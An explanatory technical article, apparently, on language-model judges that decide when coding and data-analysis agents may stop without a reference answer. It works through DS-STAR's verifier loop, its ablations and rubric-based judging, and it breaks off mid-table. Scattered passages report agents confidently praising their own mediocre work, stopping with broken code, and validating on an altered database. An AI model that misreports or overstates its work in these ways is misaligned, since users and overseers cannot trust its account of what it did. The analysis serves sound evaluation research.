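# Using a language model to judge unfinished work in coding agents when no reference answer exists

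## Why coding agents need a judge for unfinished work

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model writes code, runs it, and uses the results to decide what to write next. People use coding agents to fix bugs, build applications and answer questions about data. Most of them work in a cycle that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls the agentic loop. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the company's description of this loop, in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks its work and repeats if needed.

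The agent's cycle has to end at some point. If the correct answer were known, a simple comparison would show when to stop. In ordinary use nobody has that answer, since anyone who did would have no reason to run the agent. Many systems therefore ask a language model to examine the work so far and decide whether it is enough. A bad decision can leave broken code undetected. In May 2026, VentureBeat described an agent that stopped although several pieces of its work had never compiled, a fault that took days to catch.

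### An invented example

Suppose an analyst at a payments company asks an agent for the net sales of one merchant, Kestrel Books, in the second quarter of 2025. The agent has two files. One is a table of payments, with a row for each transaction and columns for merchant, date, amount and status (completed, refused or refund). The other is a short handbook, which defines net sales as completed payments minus refunds. Real tasks are similar but larger. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 450 data-analysis tasks. *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025) lists the files behind these tasks, which include 138,000 anonymised payments, 1,000 fee rules, a file of merchants and a business handbook.

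The agent adds one step to its plan at a time, turns the plan into code and runs the code.

| Round | Step added to the plan | What the code prints | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the table and keep the rows for Kestrel Books | 1,640 rows | Sound so far, no answer yet |
| 2 | Keep April to June and add up the amounts | €48,300 | Looks like an answer, but wrong |
| 3 | Count only completed payments and subtract refunds | €42,600 | Correct |

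The code in round 2 should have summed only the completed payments, which came to €44,100. It also added €2,700 of refused payments and €1,500 of refunds, which the table stores as positive numbers. The output shows no sign of this mistake.

The *worker* is the model or agent that writes the plan and the code. The *judge* is the language model that decides whether the work so far is enough; some papers call it a verifier or an evaluator. The same model can fill both roles under different instructions. A *round* is one pass of planning, coding, running and judging. The *execution result* is whatever running the code produces, such as a printed number, a file, a table or an error message.

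The judge assesses *sufficiency*, meaning whether the plan, as coded and run, fully answers the query. Even if the plan in round 3 read perfectly, the work would be insufficient if the code filtered on a misspelt status and returned zero. Much of a judge's design therefore concerns *grounding*, which means basing the verdict on evidence from running the code or inspecting the data, as well as on how the plan reads.

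The right verdict is "insufficient" after round 1, because steps are missing, and again after round 2, because a step is wrong. A judge that sees a sensible plan and a figure in euros might well pass the work after round 2. That would be a *false acceptance*, a pass for work that is wrong or incomplete, and the analyst would get a number 13% too high. The opposite mistake is a *false rejection*, in which the judge refuses work that is correct and complete. If the judge rejected the €42,600 of round 3, the worker would have to change a correct solution. That would waste at least a round, and the worker might subtract the refunds a second time and end with €41,100.

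The rates of the two mistakes have different denominators. For example, a judge might see 200 states of work, of which 120 are wrong or incomplete and 80 are correct and complete. If it passes 18 of the 120, its false acceptance rate is 15%. If it refuses 8 of the 80, its false rejection rate is 10%. A user who sees only the 90 states the judge passed will find that 18 of them, or 20%, are wrong. That share also depends on how good the worker is, so it does not measure the judge alone.

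### The missing checks

A *reference answer* is a known correct answer, or a hidden test suite, used to score the work. Many papers call it a ground-truth label. Benchmarks are built with one for every task, and DABstep gives credit only for an exact match with it. In software engineering, the work is often scored with unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The question about Kestrel Books has neither a known answer nor unit tests. In Google's announcement of *DS-STAR*, Yoon and Nam (2025) say this is common in data science, where many problems are open-ended and lack labels, which makes an agent's reasoning hard to verify.

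The one remaining check is whether the code runs. An error message is strong evidence of a fault, but its absence proves little, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong calculation. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent error* for a plausible but incorrect output that comes with no sign of failure. In one case, an agent had to compare two top-five rankings. It merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the program paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy 25-row table with the wrong matches. In another, an agent used a common type of join that keeps only rows with a match in both tables, which dropped a whole year of data without an error message. Silent errors made up about 70% of the failed runs in the paper's audit of DS-STAR, a Google data-science agent that already has a judge.

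The worker could write its own tests, but they can easily repeat a misunderstanding in its code. A worker that takes net sales to mean the sum of all amounts will write a test that expects €48,300, and its code will pass.

### Judging in the loop and grading afterwards

Judging unfinished work differs from grading finished answers for benchmarks, which language models also do. A grader scores an answer once, after the agent has stopped, and often has the reference answer. A judge inside the loop evaluates a partial state without a reference answer, and its verdict determines what happens next. A grader would rightly give round 1 of the example a zero, but that score would be of little use to the loop because the worker had made no mistake and only needed to continue. The research paper *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) separates the two roles. Its scoring function compares the output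 with the ground truth, while its judge receives only the query, the plan, the code and the execution result.

Errors also have different effects in grading and in the loop. A grader that sometimes errs can still rank two systems correctly over several hundred tasks, since many of its errors cancel out. In the loop, each false acceptance gives someone a wrong answer, and the judge has to reject every unfinished state it sees before the work is ready. If its errors were independent, the judge with a 15% false acceptance rate would have a 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, chance of stopping the loop too early when it faced four unfinished states in a row. Verdicts on the same task are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure may well be lower, but an error rate that is tolerable for a single grading can be too high for a loop.

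### Early history, 2023 and 2024

Language models first became established as judges of finished text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had models such as GPT-4 compare chatbot answers to open-ended questions, then checked the models' judgments against about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

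GPT-4 did much worse at judging mathematics. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step first cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could fail to grade a problem that it solved when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence about today's judges. Still, a judge of unfinished work is in the same position as GPT-4 was in those 14 trials, because it sees a confident answer and has no reference solution to compare it with.

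In the same year, researchers began building checks into the agents themselves. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the model the results of running its code, including unit test results when the task description supplied tests. Wang and colleagues (2023) came closer to the modern judge in *Voyager*, which describes an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 received the agent's current state and task, reasoned about whether the agent had succeeded, and gave a true-or-false verdict, with a critique if it judged that the agent had failed. Success is fairly easy to judge in a game because the game state shows, for example, whether the agent has the raw iron it needs.

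*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third model that wrote down lessons from failed attempts, and ran the loop until the evaluator accepted the result. For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself. The share of correct solutions rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The self-written tests explain much of the difference. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed all their tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the agent submitted these wrong solutions without trying again.

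Shinn and colleagues preferred a failed test on a correct solution to a passed test on a wrong one, because the agent might notice that the test was at fault and leave its code alone. But in another experiment, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, they removed the tests and had the agent keep revising without any signal to stop. It solved 52%, fewer than the 60% that the model solved in a single attempt, because it damaged code that had been correct.

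In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their reasoning without such outside signals. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Several earlier successes, including Reflexion's on reasoning questions, had used correct answers in this way. The models could sometimes fix a mistake but could not reliably detect whether they had made one. Huang and colleagues recommended using outside feedback, such as code execution, wherever it exists.

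Later work has weakened this finding but not overturned it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that newer models gain from rechecking their answers, most clearly when the answers are easy to verify. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 79% to 93% on logic puzzles whose solutions can be checked line by line. They did not test code writing. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

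Zhang's accounting shows why indiscriminate revision is risky. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Llama-3.1-8B started with 17.4% accuracy on GSM8K. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, for a gain of about 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started above roughly 65% would have lost accuracy. The expected gain from another round therefore shrinks as the work improves, and an agent that cannot tell good work from bad cannot know when another round is likely to do more harm than good.

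Data-science agents of the period relied heavily on whether their code ran, the one outside signal they always had. *Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that breaks a problem into a graph of smaller tasks and marks a task as successful if its code runs. If the code fails, the agent debugs it up to a set number of times, then marks the task as failed and redraws that part of the graph. Nam and colleagues later criticised this design for treating execution as the sole proxy for correctness. This slightly overstates the case, because Hong and colleagues also mention verification checks that can send code back for another attempt. But round 2 of the Kestrel Books example would satisfy their rule for success.

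Since then the separate judge has moved from research prototypes into widely used products. Anthropic gave one reason for using one in a March 2026 account of its experiments. Its engineers found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that it is far easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a worker critical of itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can now set a goal, and a second model decides after each turn whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. According to Anthropic's documentation, this judge runs no commands and opens no files, so it can rely only on what the worker has already shown in the conversation. OpenAI's Codex has a similar command, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that the agent may work for many hours and will stop when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition.

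## The judging loop step by step in DS-STAR

In DS-STAR, a separate judge decides after every round whether the agent may stop. Nam and colleagues published the algorithm, the prompts and the log of a complete run, so readers can trace the basis for each verdict and its effect. The system's roles include a planner, a coder, a judge and a router. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled every role, with different instructions for each.

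### From the data files to a first result

DS-STAR starts by describing the data. For each file, the model writes a short Python script that loads the file and prints its main properties, such as a table's column names and a few sample rows. The system runs these scripts and keeps their output as file descriptions. The scripts can also describe files without rows, such as a handbook, which agents that only display sample rows cannot do. If there are more than 100 files, DS-STAR compares the descriptions with the query and uses only those most similar to it.

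The planner then reads the query and the descriptions and proposes a single step. Under its instructions, the step should be very simple and need not answer the question yet. For the Kestrel Books query, the first step might be to load the payments and keep only that merchant's rows. The coder writes a script for the step, and the system runs it.

If the script crashes, a debugger rewrites it using the error message and the file descriptions, because the message alone may not include a column's actual name. Most of the code that reaches the judge has therefore run without an error, and its remaining faults don't trigger error messages.

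### The verdict

The judge now gives its verdict, which the paper writes as a function of four inputs:

v = A_verifier(p, q, s, r)

- A_verifier is the judge, meaning the language model with the judging prompt.
- p is the whole plan so far, including the newest step.
- q is the user's query.
- s is the current script, which is meant to carry out the whole plan.
- r is the execution result of that script.
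- v is the verdict, either "sufficient" or "insufficient".

The judge receives the script and its result so that it can assess whether the code implements the plan well and whether the output contains what the query asks for. The formula doesn't include the file descriptions, although the planner, the coder and the router all receive them. In the Kestrel Books example, the judge couldn't detect that the table stores refunds as positive numbers unless the plan, the code or the output showed it.

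The short prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and check whether the plan and its code are "enough to answer the question". It then lists the plan's numbered steps, the code, the code's output and the question. The model must answer "Yes" if the work is enough and "No" otherwise. Nam and colleagues do not define "enough" in the prompt or list any conditions for it, and the required answer does not include reasons.

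### The router and the shortened plan

A "No" can mean that the plan is sound but unfinished, or that one of its steps is wrong. A second call to the model, the router, has to tell these cases apart:

w = A_router(p, q, r, d)

Here d stands for the file descriptions, and w is either "Add Step" or the number of a faulty step. The router receives the execution result but not the code. It must also diagnose the problem itself, because the judge passes on only its rejection.

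If the router outputs "Add Step", the planner adds the next step to the current plan. If it names a step, DS-STAR deletes that step and every step after it, and the planner continues from what is left. In both cases, the coder writes a new script, the system runs it, and the judge checks again. After round 2 of the Kestrel Books example, the router should name step 2, which added up all the amounts, because adding another step that uses that total would leave the fault in place.

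The DS-STAR paper is inconsistent about whether the router can name the first step as wrong. The main text excludes that step, but the algorithm and the prompt allow it. Allowing it is the better choice, because an error such as a wrong filter in the first step carries through to every later step.

DS-STAR deletes a faulty step and has the planner write a new one. Nam and colleagues also tried having the model edit the faulty step, but it often produced an overly complicated replacement, which the router then frequently flagged again in the next round. They give no figures for this comparison. Deletion lets the planner start fresh, and it may write a different step because language models generate text with some randomness. However, deletion also removes any sound steps after the faulty one.

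The cut applies only to the plan. The coder still receives the old script as its starting point, including the code for the deleted step. The coder's prompt describes that script as an implementation of the previous steps, which is no longer quite accurate, so the coder has to infer which code to remove.

### A logged run

The published log records the loop running on a DABstep question about a merchant called Rafa_AI. The question is how much more the merchant would have paid in fees in February 2023 if the rate in fee rule 17 had been 99. Each fee in this dataset equals a fixed amount + (rate × payment value / 10,000). Rounds in the log are numbered from 0.

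| Round | Newest step in the plan | Verdict | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep Rafa_AI's payments from February 2023 | Insufficient | Add a step |
| 1 | Find the fee for each payment and add up the fees | Insufficient | Add a step |
| 2 | Change the rate in rule 17, recalculate all fees and take the difference | Insufficient | Step 3 is wrong |
| 3 | Select the payments that rule 17 covers and multiply their total value by the change in the rate | Insufficient | Step 3 is wrong |
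| 4 | Apply the same formula to the total of €686.48 | Insufficient | Add a step |
| 5 | Calculate the old and new fees for the payments under rule 17 and subtract | Sufficient | – |

The rate rose by 39, from 60 to 99, so the formula in round 3 gives 39 × 686.48 / 10,000, or about €2.677. Rounds 4 and 5 produced the same number. The judge rejected it twice before accepting it, and DS-STAR delivered it as 2.677272.

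DABstep keeps its reference answers hidden, so the log doesn't show whether the figure is correct. If it is correct, the refusal in round 3 looks like a false rejection. The refusal in round 4 is easier to defend, because that script hard-coded the €686.48. If the figure is wrong, round 5 was a false acceptance. The accepted script tests only five of the nine conditions that a fee rule can set, whereas the script from round 1 tested all nine. This makes no difference if rule 17 leaves the other four open, as the plan in round 3 implies, but the accepted script doesn't check this.

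Round 4 also shows a weakness in how DS-STAR removes steps from a plan. The planner receives the shortened plan and the latest output, but no record of the deleted step. It proposed the same calculation that the router had just deleted, using the total that the rejected script had printed. Listing discarded steps in the planner's prompt might prevent such repeats, but it could also lead the planner to propose those steps again. The paper does not test this.

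### What happens at the round limit

The loop also ends after a set number of rounds. This limit is 20 in the paper's experiments, but Nam and colleagues give it as 10 in Google's announcement. If the judge has accepted nothing by then, DS-STAR builds its final answer from its current plan. A last role, the finalizer, rewrites the script to print the answer in the required format, for example rounded to two decimal places.

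The algorithm returns only this script, without the last verdict. If the loop runs out of rounds, the user therefore can't tell that the judge rejected every version it checked. Even when the judge accepts a version, it does not check the finalizer's rewritten script.

Read literally, the algorithm can return work that the judge has not evaluated. If the judge rejects the work in the last permitted pass, the loop still adds a step, writes new code and runs it before ending. A team that copies the design could add one more call to the judge to check this last attempt, and attach the verdict to the answer.

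### Results, rounds and cost

Nam and colleagues report that DS-STAR solved 63 of DABstep's 72 easy tasks (87.50%) and 171 of its 378 hard tasks (45.24%). This put it at the top of the benchmark's public leaderboard on 18 September 2025.

On its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.70% of the hard tasks. Of the four other agent frameworks the researchers ran on the same model, DA-Agent did best with 22.49%. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, reached 10.05%. Data Interpreter, which treats a task as successful once its code runs, solved 3.44%. DS-STAR's closest competitor was Amity DA Agent, a commercial system that solved 41.01%, 16 fewer hard tasks than DS-STAR.

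DS-STAR solved 43.12% of the hard tasks with GPT-5 in all roles and 28.57% with the open model DeepSeek-V3. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also beat the best alternative on two other benchmarks, scoring 44.7% against 39.8% on KramaBench and 38.5% against 37.0% on DA-Code.

Hard tasks took 5.6 rounds on average and easy tasks took 3.0. More than half of the easy tasks ended after a single round, so the rest must have averaged more than five rounds. Almost all hard tasks (98%) needed at least one refinement.

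These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the judge accepted work that led to a wrong answer. DS-STAR got 207 hard tasks wrong, and in each case either the judge had accepted the work or the loop had reached its limit. If the average of 5.6 rounds counts each loop that reached the limit as 20 rounds, at most about 76 hard tasks can have reached it, because nearly all hard tasks took at least two rounds and more 20-round loops would raise the average. The judge must then have accepted the work on at least 131 of the tasks that DS-STAR got wrong. That is about a third of all hard tasks, which is different from the judge's false acceptance rate. In a few of these cases, the finalizer may have introduced the error after the judge accepted the work.

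DS-STAR costs more than simpler agents. Nam and colleagues measured the following averages per task, using only ten development tasks:

| | ReAct | DS-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Input tokens | 44,691 | 154,669 |
| Output tokens | 2,928 | 3,373 |
| Cost | $0.09 | $0.23 |
| Time | 73 seconds | 176 seconds |

Providers bill by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Nearly all the extra cost comes from input tokens, and the researchers attribute these mainly to the file descriptions. The judge's prompt contains no file descriptions, so its calls are probably cheap. A refusal by the judge costs more because it triggers calls to the router, the planner and the coder, then another to the judge.

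The average of $0.23 probably understates the cost of hard tasks. The first round and the finalizer together take four calls, and each further round takes four more, so 12.7 calls correspond to about three rounds. Hard tasks average 5.6 rounds, which would take about 22 calls and cost around $0.40 at the same price per call.

### What the ablations show about the judge

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Nam and colleagues did this for the file descriptions, the judge and the router, and tried a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. Its last column gives a 95% interval for the change, calculated as if each version had run on its own random sample of 378 hard tasks.

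| Version | Easy tasks solved (of 72) | Hard tasks solved (of 378) | Hard accuracy | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DS-STAR | 63 | 171 | 45.24% | – |
| No file descriptions | 54 | 102 | 26.98% | −18.3 (−25.0 to −11.5) |
| No judge, whole plan written at once | 60 | 131 | 34.66% | −10.6 (−17.5 to −3.6) |
| No router, steps only added | 57 | 151 | 39.95% | −5.3 (−12.3 to +1.7) |
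| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 60 | 161 | 42.59% | −2.6 (−9.7 to +4.4) |

The file descriptions made the largest difference. Without them, DS-STAR still had its judge and router but solved only 17 more of the hard tasks than DA-Agent.

The version without a judge solved 40 fewer hard tasks than the full system, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Nam and colleagues credit stepwise planning with checks by the judge, which fairly describes what they tested. But the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect, because the version without it also could not look at an intermediate result before choosing the next step. It wrote its whole plan at once and accepted the plan as soon as the code ran. For the Kestrel Books query, a planner that has seen the status column in a first output might exclude refused payments without any judge.

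A cleaner experiment would keep the stepwise planning and change only the rule for stopping. For example, the planner could decide when the work is finished, or the loop could run for a fixed number of rounds. Without such a test, the judge's share of the 10.6 points is unknown.

The version without a router kept the judge and the stepwise planning, but it responded to every refusal by adding a step to the existing plan. It solved 151 hard tasks, 20 more than the version without a judge and 20 fewer than the full system. This fits the idea that a refusal is more useful when the agent can undo a mistake, though sampling error could explain either gap on its own.

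The result with Llama 3.1 8B is the hardest to interpret. Nam and colleagues conclude that small open models can also verify effectively whether a plan is sufficient. The gap to the full system was only 10 tasks. For a share P of solved tasks out of n, the standard error is:

√(P × (1 − P) / n)

With P = 0.4524 and n = 378, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. It is 2.5 points for the version with Llama, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 2.6 points. The data are compatible with a small judge that is as good as the large one, and also with one that lowers the system's score by nearly 10 points.

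Both versions ran on the same tasks, so a paired comparison, which counts the tasks that exactly one version got right, would be more precise. A net difference of 10 would be distinguishable from chance only if there were fewer than about 25 such tasks, for instance split 17 to 7. Two long runs of a language model can easily differ on more tasks than that, but the paper gives only total scores, so the actual number is unknown.

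The tasks also resemble one another, which makes the true uncertainty larger. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) found that the 450 DABstep tasks come from 113 question templates, filled in with different merchants, months and thresholds. Twelve templates account for half of the tasks. An agent that misunderstands one common template may fail dozens of tasks at once, so the 378 hard tasks provide less information than 378 unrelated questions.

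Even a reliably small gap could mean either that Llama 3.1 8B judges sufficiency well or that the final score depends little on how good the judge is. Another test gives some support to the second explanation, since hiding the code and its output from the judge lowered accuracy on hard tasks only to 43.92%. Labelled verdicts could distinguish the two explanations by showing how often each judge passed wrong work and rejected correct work, but Nam and colleagues report only the accuracy of the whole system.

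### DABstep in late 2026

DS-STAR's score is no longer close to the best. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) reports that the company's Data Explorer solved 89.95% of the hard tasks, ahead of AntGroup's DataPilot with 87.57%. In the same comparison, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, which worked out every task from scratch, reached 66.93%. In September 2026, Ye found that Data Explorer and DataPilot still held the top two places among the entries the organisers had validated.

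NVIDIA's system does most of its work in advance. A large model first solves a batch of sample tasks, compares its results with the known answers, and condenses the working code into a library of functions. A smaller model then answers each new question in about 20 seconds using these functions. A large model reviews finished solutions offline, so judging doesn't delay the answer. It checks that similar questions were treated consistently and adds its findings to the instructions for later runs. This design suits a company that asks many similar questions of the same data and has some verified answers. It is less useful to an analyst with a new dataset and no reference answers.

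Written knowledge about the data can have a similarly large effect. Many hard tasks depend on a convention in the fee table, where an empty field means that a rule applies to every value. A script that ignores this convention gives a wrong answer without raising an error. Ye let agents look up such rules one at a time as they worked. With the best of four models, accuracy on hard tasks was 37.0% when agents had only the structure of the tables and 77.4% when they could also look up the rules. *Context belongs in the warehouse*, by the database company MotherDuck, describes a similar method. Using it, the small model Gemini 3 Flash answered 418 of 419 held-out questions correctly.

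Such scores partly reflect how narrow the benchmark is. It has only a few types of question, which favours functions written in advance, and Ye recovered the answers to 59 hard tasks from public sources. The payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face, which run the benchmark, have announced a second version. Their *DABStep Leaderboard* accepts no new entries in its validated ranking, but teams can still submit results to an unvalidated one.

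A newer model does not automatically improve DS-STAR. Yan and colleagues reran it in 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 86.1% of the easy tasks but only 22.8% of the hard ones. They used a setting that removes most of the randomness, which DS-STAR depends on when it deletes a step and tries again.

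## What to ask the judge

DS-STAR's judge answers one question, whether the plan and its code are enough to answer the query. That question combines four others:

- Does the plan address the query?
- Does the code carry out the plan?
- Does the output contain the needed information?
- Is that information right?

The answers can differ. Suppose the worker in the Kestrel Books example reaches the right plan in round 3, but its code filters for refunds with the status "refunded", while the table uses "refund". The filter finds no rows, so the code subtracts nothing and prints €44,100, which is €1,500 too high.

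| State of the work | Plan addresses query | Code carries out plan | Output contains the information | Information is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, rows selected | Not yet | Yes | No | – |
| Round 2, all amounts added up | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Round 3 with the wrong status name | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Round 3 as it should be | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The judge should answer "No" for each of the top three states, but the worker should respond differently to each. After round 1 it should continue, and after round 2 it should change the plan. When the status name is wrong, it should keep the plan and change one word of the code. DS-STAR's router can only add or delete a step, so in that case it would have to discard a sound step.

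A single "Yes" also doesn't show which of the four questions the judge considered. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models as judges of security reports about invented cloud systems with planted flaws. The prompt asked for a free-form verdict but didn't ask whether the report was complete. All three models passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that left out one of the planted flaws, and the other two models passed 75% and 83% of these.

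The fourth question is the hardest because the judge has no reference answer. Good answers to the other three questions don't settle it, since a correct plan and correct code still produce a wrong total if the payments table lists some transactions twice. The judge can only look for signs of an error, such as an implausible row count.

### Yes or no, or a score

A program can easily act on a yes or no, but that answer doesn't show how close the decision was. A score does, and a team can make the judge stricter by raising the passing score.

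The same score means different things from different models. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. Lowering the threshold made Sonnet pass more of the reports with a missing finding, from none at 5 to 58.3% at 4 and 95.8% at 3. A team therefore has to set the threshold separately for each judge model, and needs some labelled examples to do so.

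*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of scores, their coarseness. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, while LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a model gives one piece of work a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge gives both a 5, but the weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

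The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated runs of the judge:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

- x is the task, and τ is the record of what the agent did.
- C is the number of criteria, and K is the number of times the judge scores each one.
- p(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability that the model assigns to score level v_g under criterion c.
- φ(v_g) is the numerical value of that level.

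The judge receives a task, the criteria and two attempts, and scores each attempt from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). For coding, the three criteria are that the attempt meets all the requirements, that its output has the expected format, and that the logs contain no signs of failure. Kwok and colleagues split the judgment this way because a judge given a compound question often focuses on its most noticeable part. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the successful attempt over a failed one in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs with a single criterion, and in 78.3% with all three together.

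Using the scores to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the share of tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% in a single attempt and 86.5% when the scores were used to choose among five. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, choosing among attempts by three models gave a solve rate of 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

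Choosing the best attempt is easier than deciding whether any attempt is good enough, and Kwok and colleagues did not test a threshold for stopping. One of their cases suggests why this matters. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt properly compared the old and new outputs, while another compared them on an altered copy of the database and failed the hidden test. An ordinary judge scoring from 1 to 5 tied the two attempts in 88 of 100 trials. Weighted averages on a 20-level scale removed all the ties and put the correct attempt first in 77 trials. But where both attempts scored 5 out of 5, a judge deciding when the agent should stop would have accepted either one. Giving the bad attempt a slightly lower score would help only if the threshold fell between the two scores.

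The scores are also a weak guide to whether an unfinished attempt is on track, because they tend to rise even when the agent is failing. Kwok and colleagues scored attempts step by step and measured the rank correlation between score and step order, which is 1 when the score always rises. It was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones.

Some providers do not reveal the probabilities that the method needs. One workaround is to have GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both attempts and give it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. This combination picked the right attempt in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 scored the attempts itself in whole numbers.

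### A list of acceptance criteria

*Acceptance criteria* are a written list of conditions the work must meet to pass. For Kestrel Books, the criteria might be that the total covers April to June 2025, counts only completed payments and subtracts refunds. A failed criterion shows the worker what to change. The benchmark *ShellBench* (2026) uses a strict form of this method for everyday agent tasks. Its judge grades one yes-or-no criterion per turn, and the work passes only if it meets every criterion.

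Judging criteria separately takes more calls but is more accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments with human labels on 843 criteria for coding agents, whose records averaged 49,400 tokens. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria) of 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for human annotators. When a single call contained four or five criteria, every model tested did worse, often by more than ten points.

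The judges mainly erred by treating partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion or by adding demands that the criterion did not contain. A stricter prompt did not help every model. An instruction to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points.

Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Nam and colleagues tried as DS-STAR's judge, scored only 61.7% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. DS-STAR's judge reads far shorter material, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, Llama's low accuracy supports the explanation that DS-STAR's score depends little on how good its judge is.

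Requiring every criterion to pass has a hidden cost, because small errors multiply. If criterion i wrongly fails a correct piece of work with probability f_i, and these errors are independent, then:

P(correct work passes) = (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_n)

Asgari and colleagues give an example in which ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct work, so together they pass only about 60% of it, although no single criterion looks faulty. Allowing one failed criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed one model-written list from 5.6% to 69.4%. This is dangerous if the failed criterion is essential, so a list should separate essential conditions from desirable ones.

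The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that when completeness matters, judges do better considering a detailed list all at once than taking each item separately, because omissions are hard to see one criterion at a time. A reasonable compromise is to check the specific conditions in separate calls and then ask in one more call whether anything is missing.

### Agentic Rubrics: criteria from the repository

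Someone has to write the criteria, and a user's request rarely contains enough detail. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give this job to an agent that first explores the repository, meaning the project's collection of code files. The agent can search and open files and run commands, but it does not solve the task. It writes a list of yes-or-no criteria under four headings:

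- **File change:** the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- **Specification:** the change does what the issue description requires.
- **Integrity:** the change does not weaken tests or break existing interfaces.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A separate judge reads the issue, the criteria and a proposed patch (a set of code changes), and marks each criterion as met or unmet without running any code. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

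Raghavendra and colleagues had two open models write 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and compared ways of choosing one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria and GPT-5 applied them.

| How the patch was chosen | Issues solved, Qwen3-32B | Issues solved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge without criteria | 37.1% | 50.2% |
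| By Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

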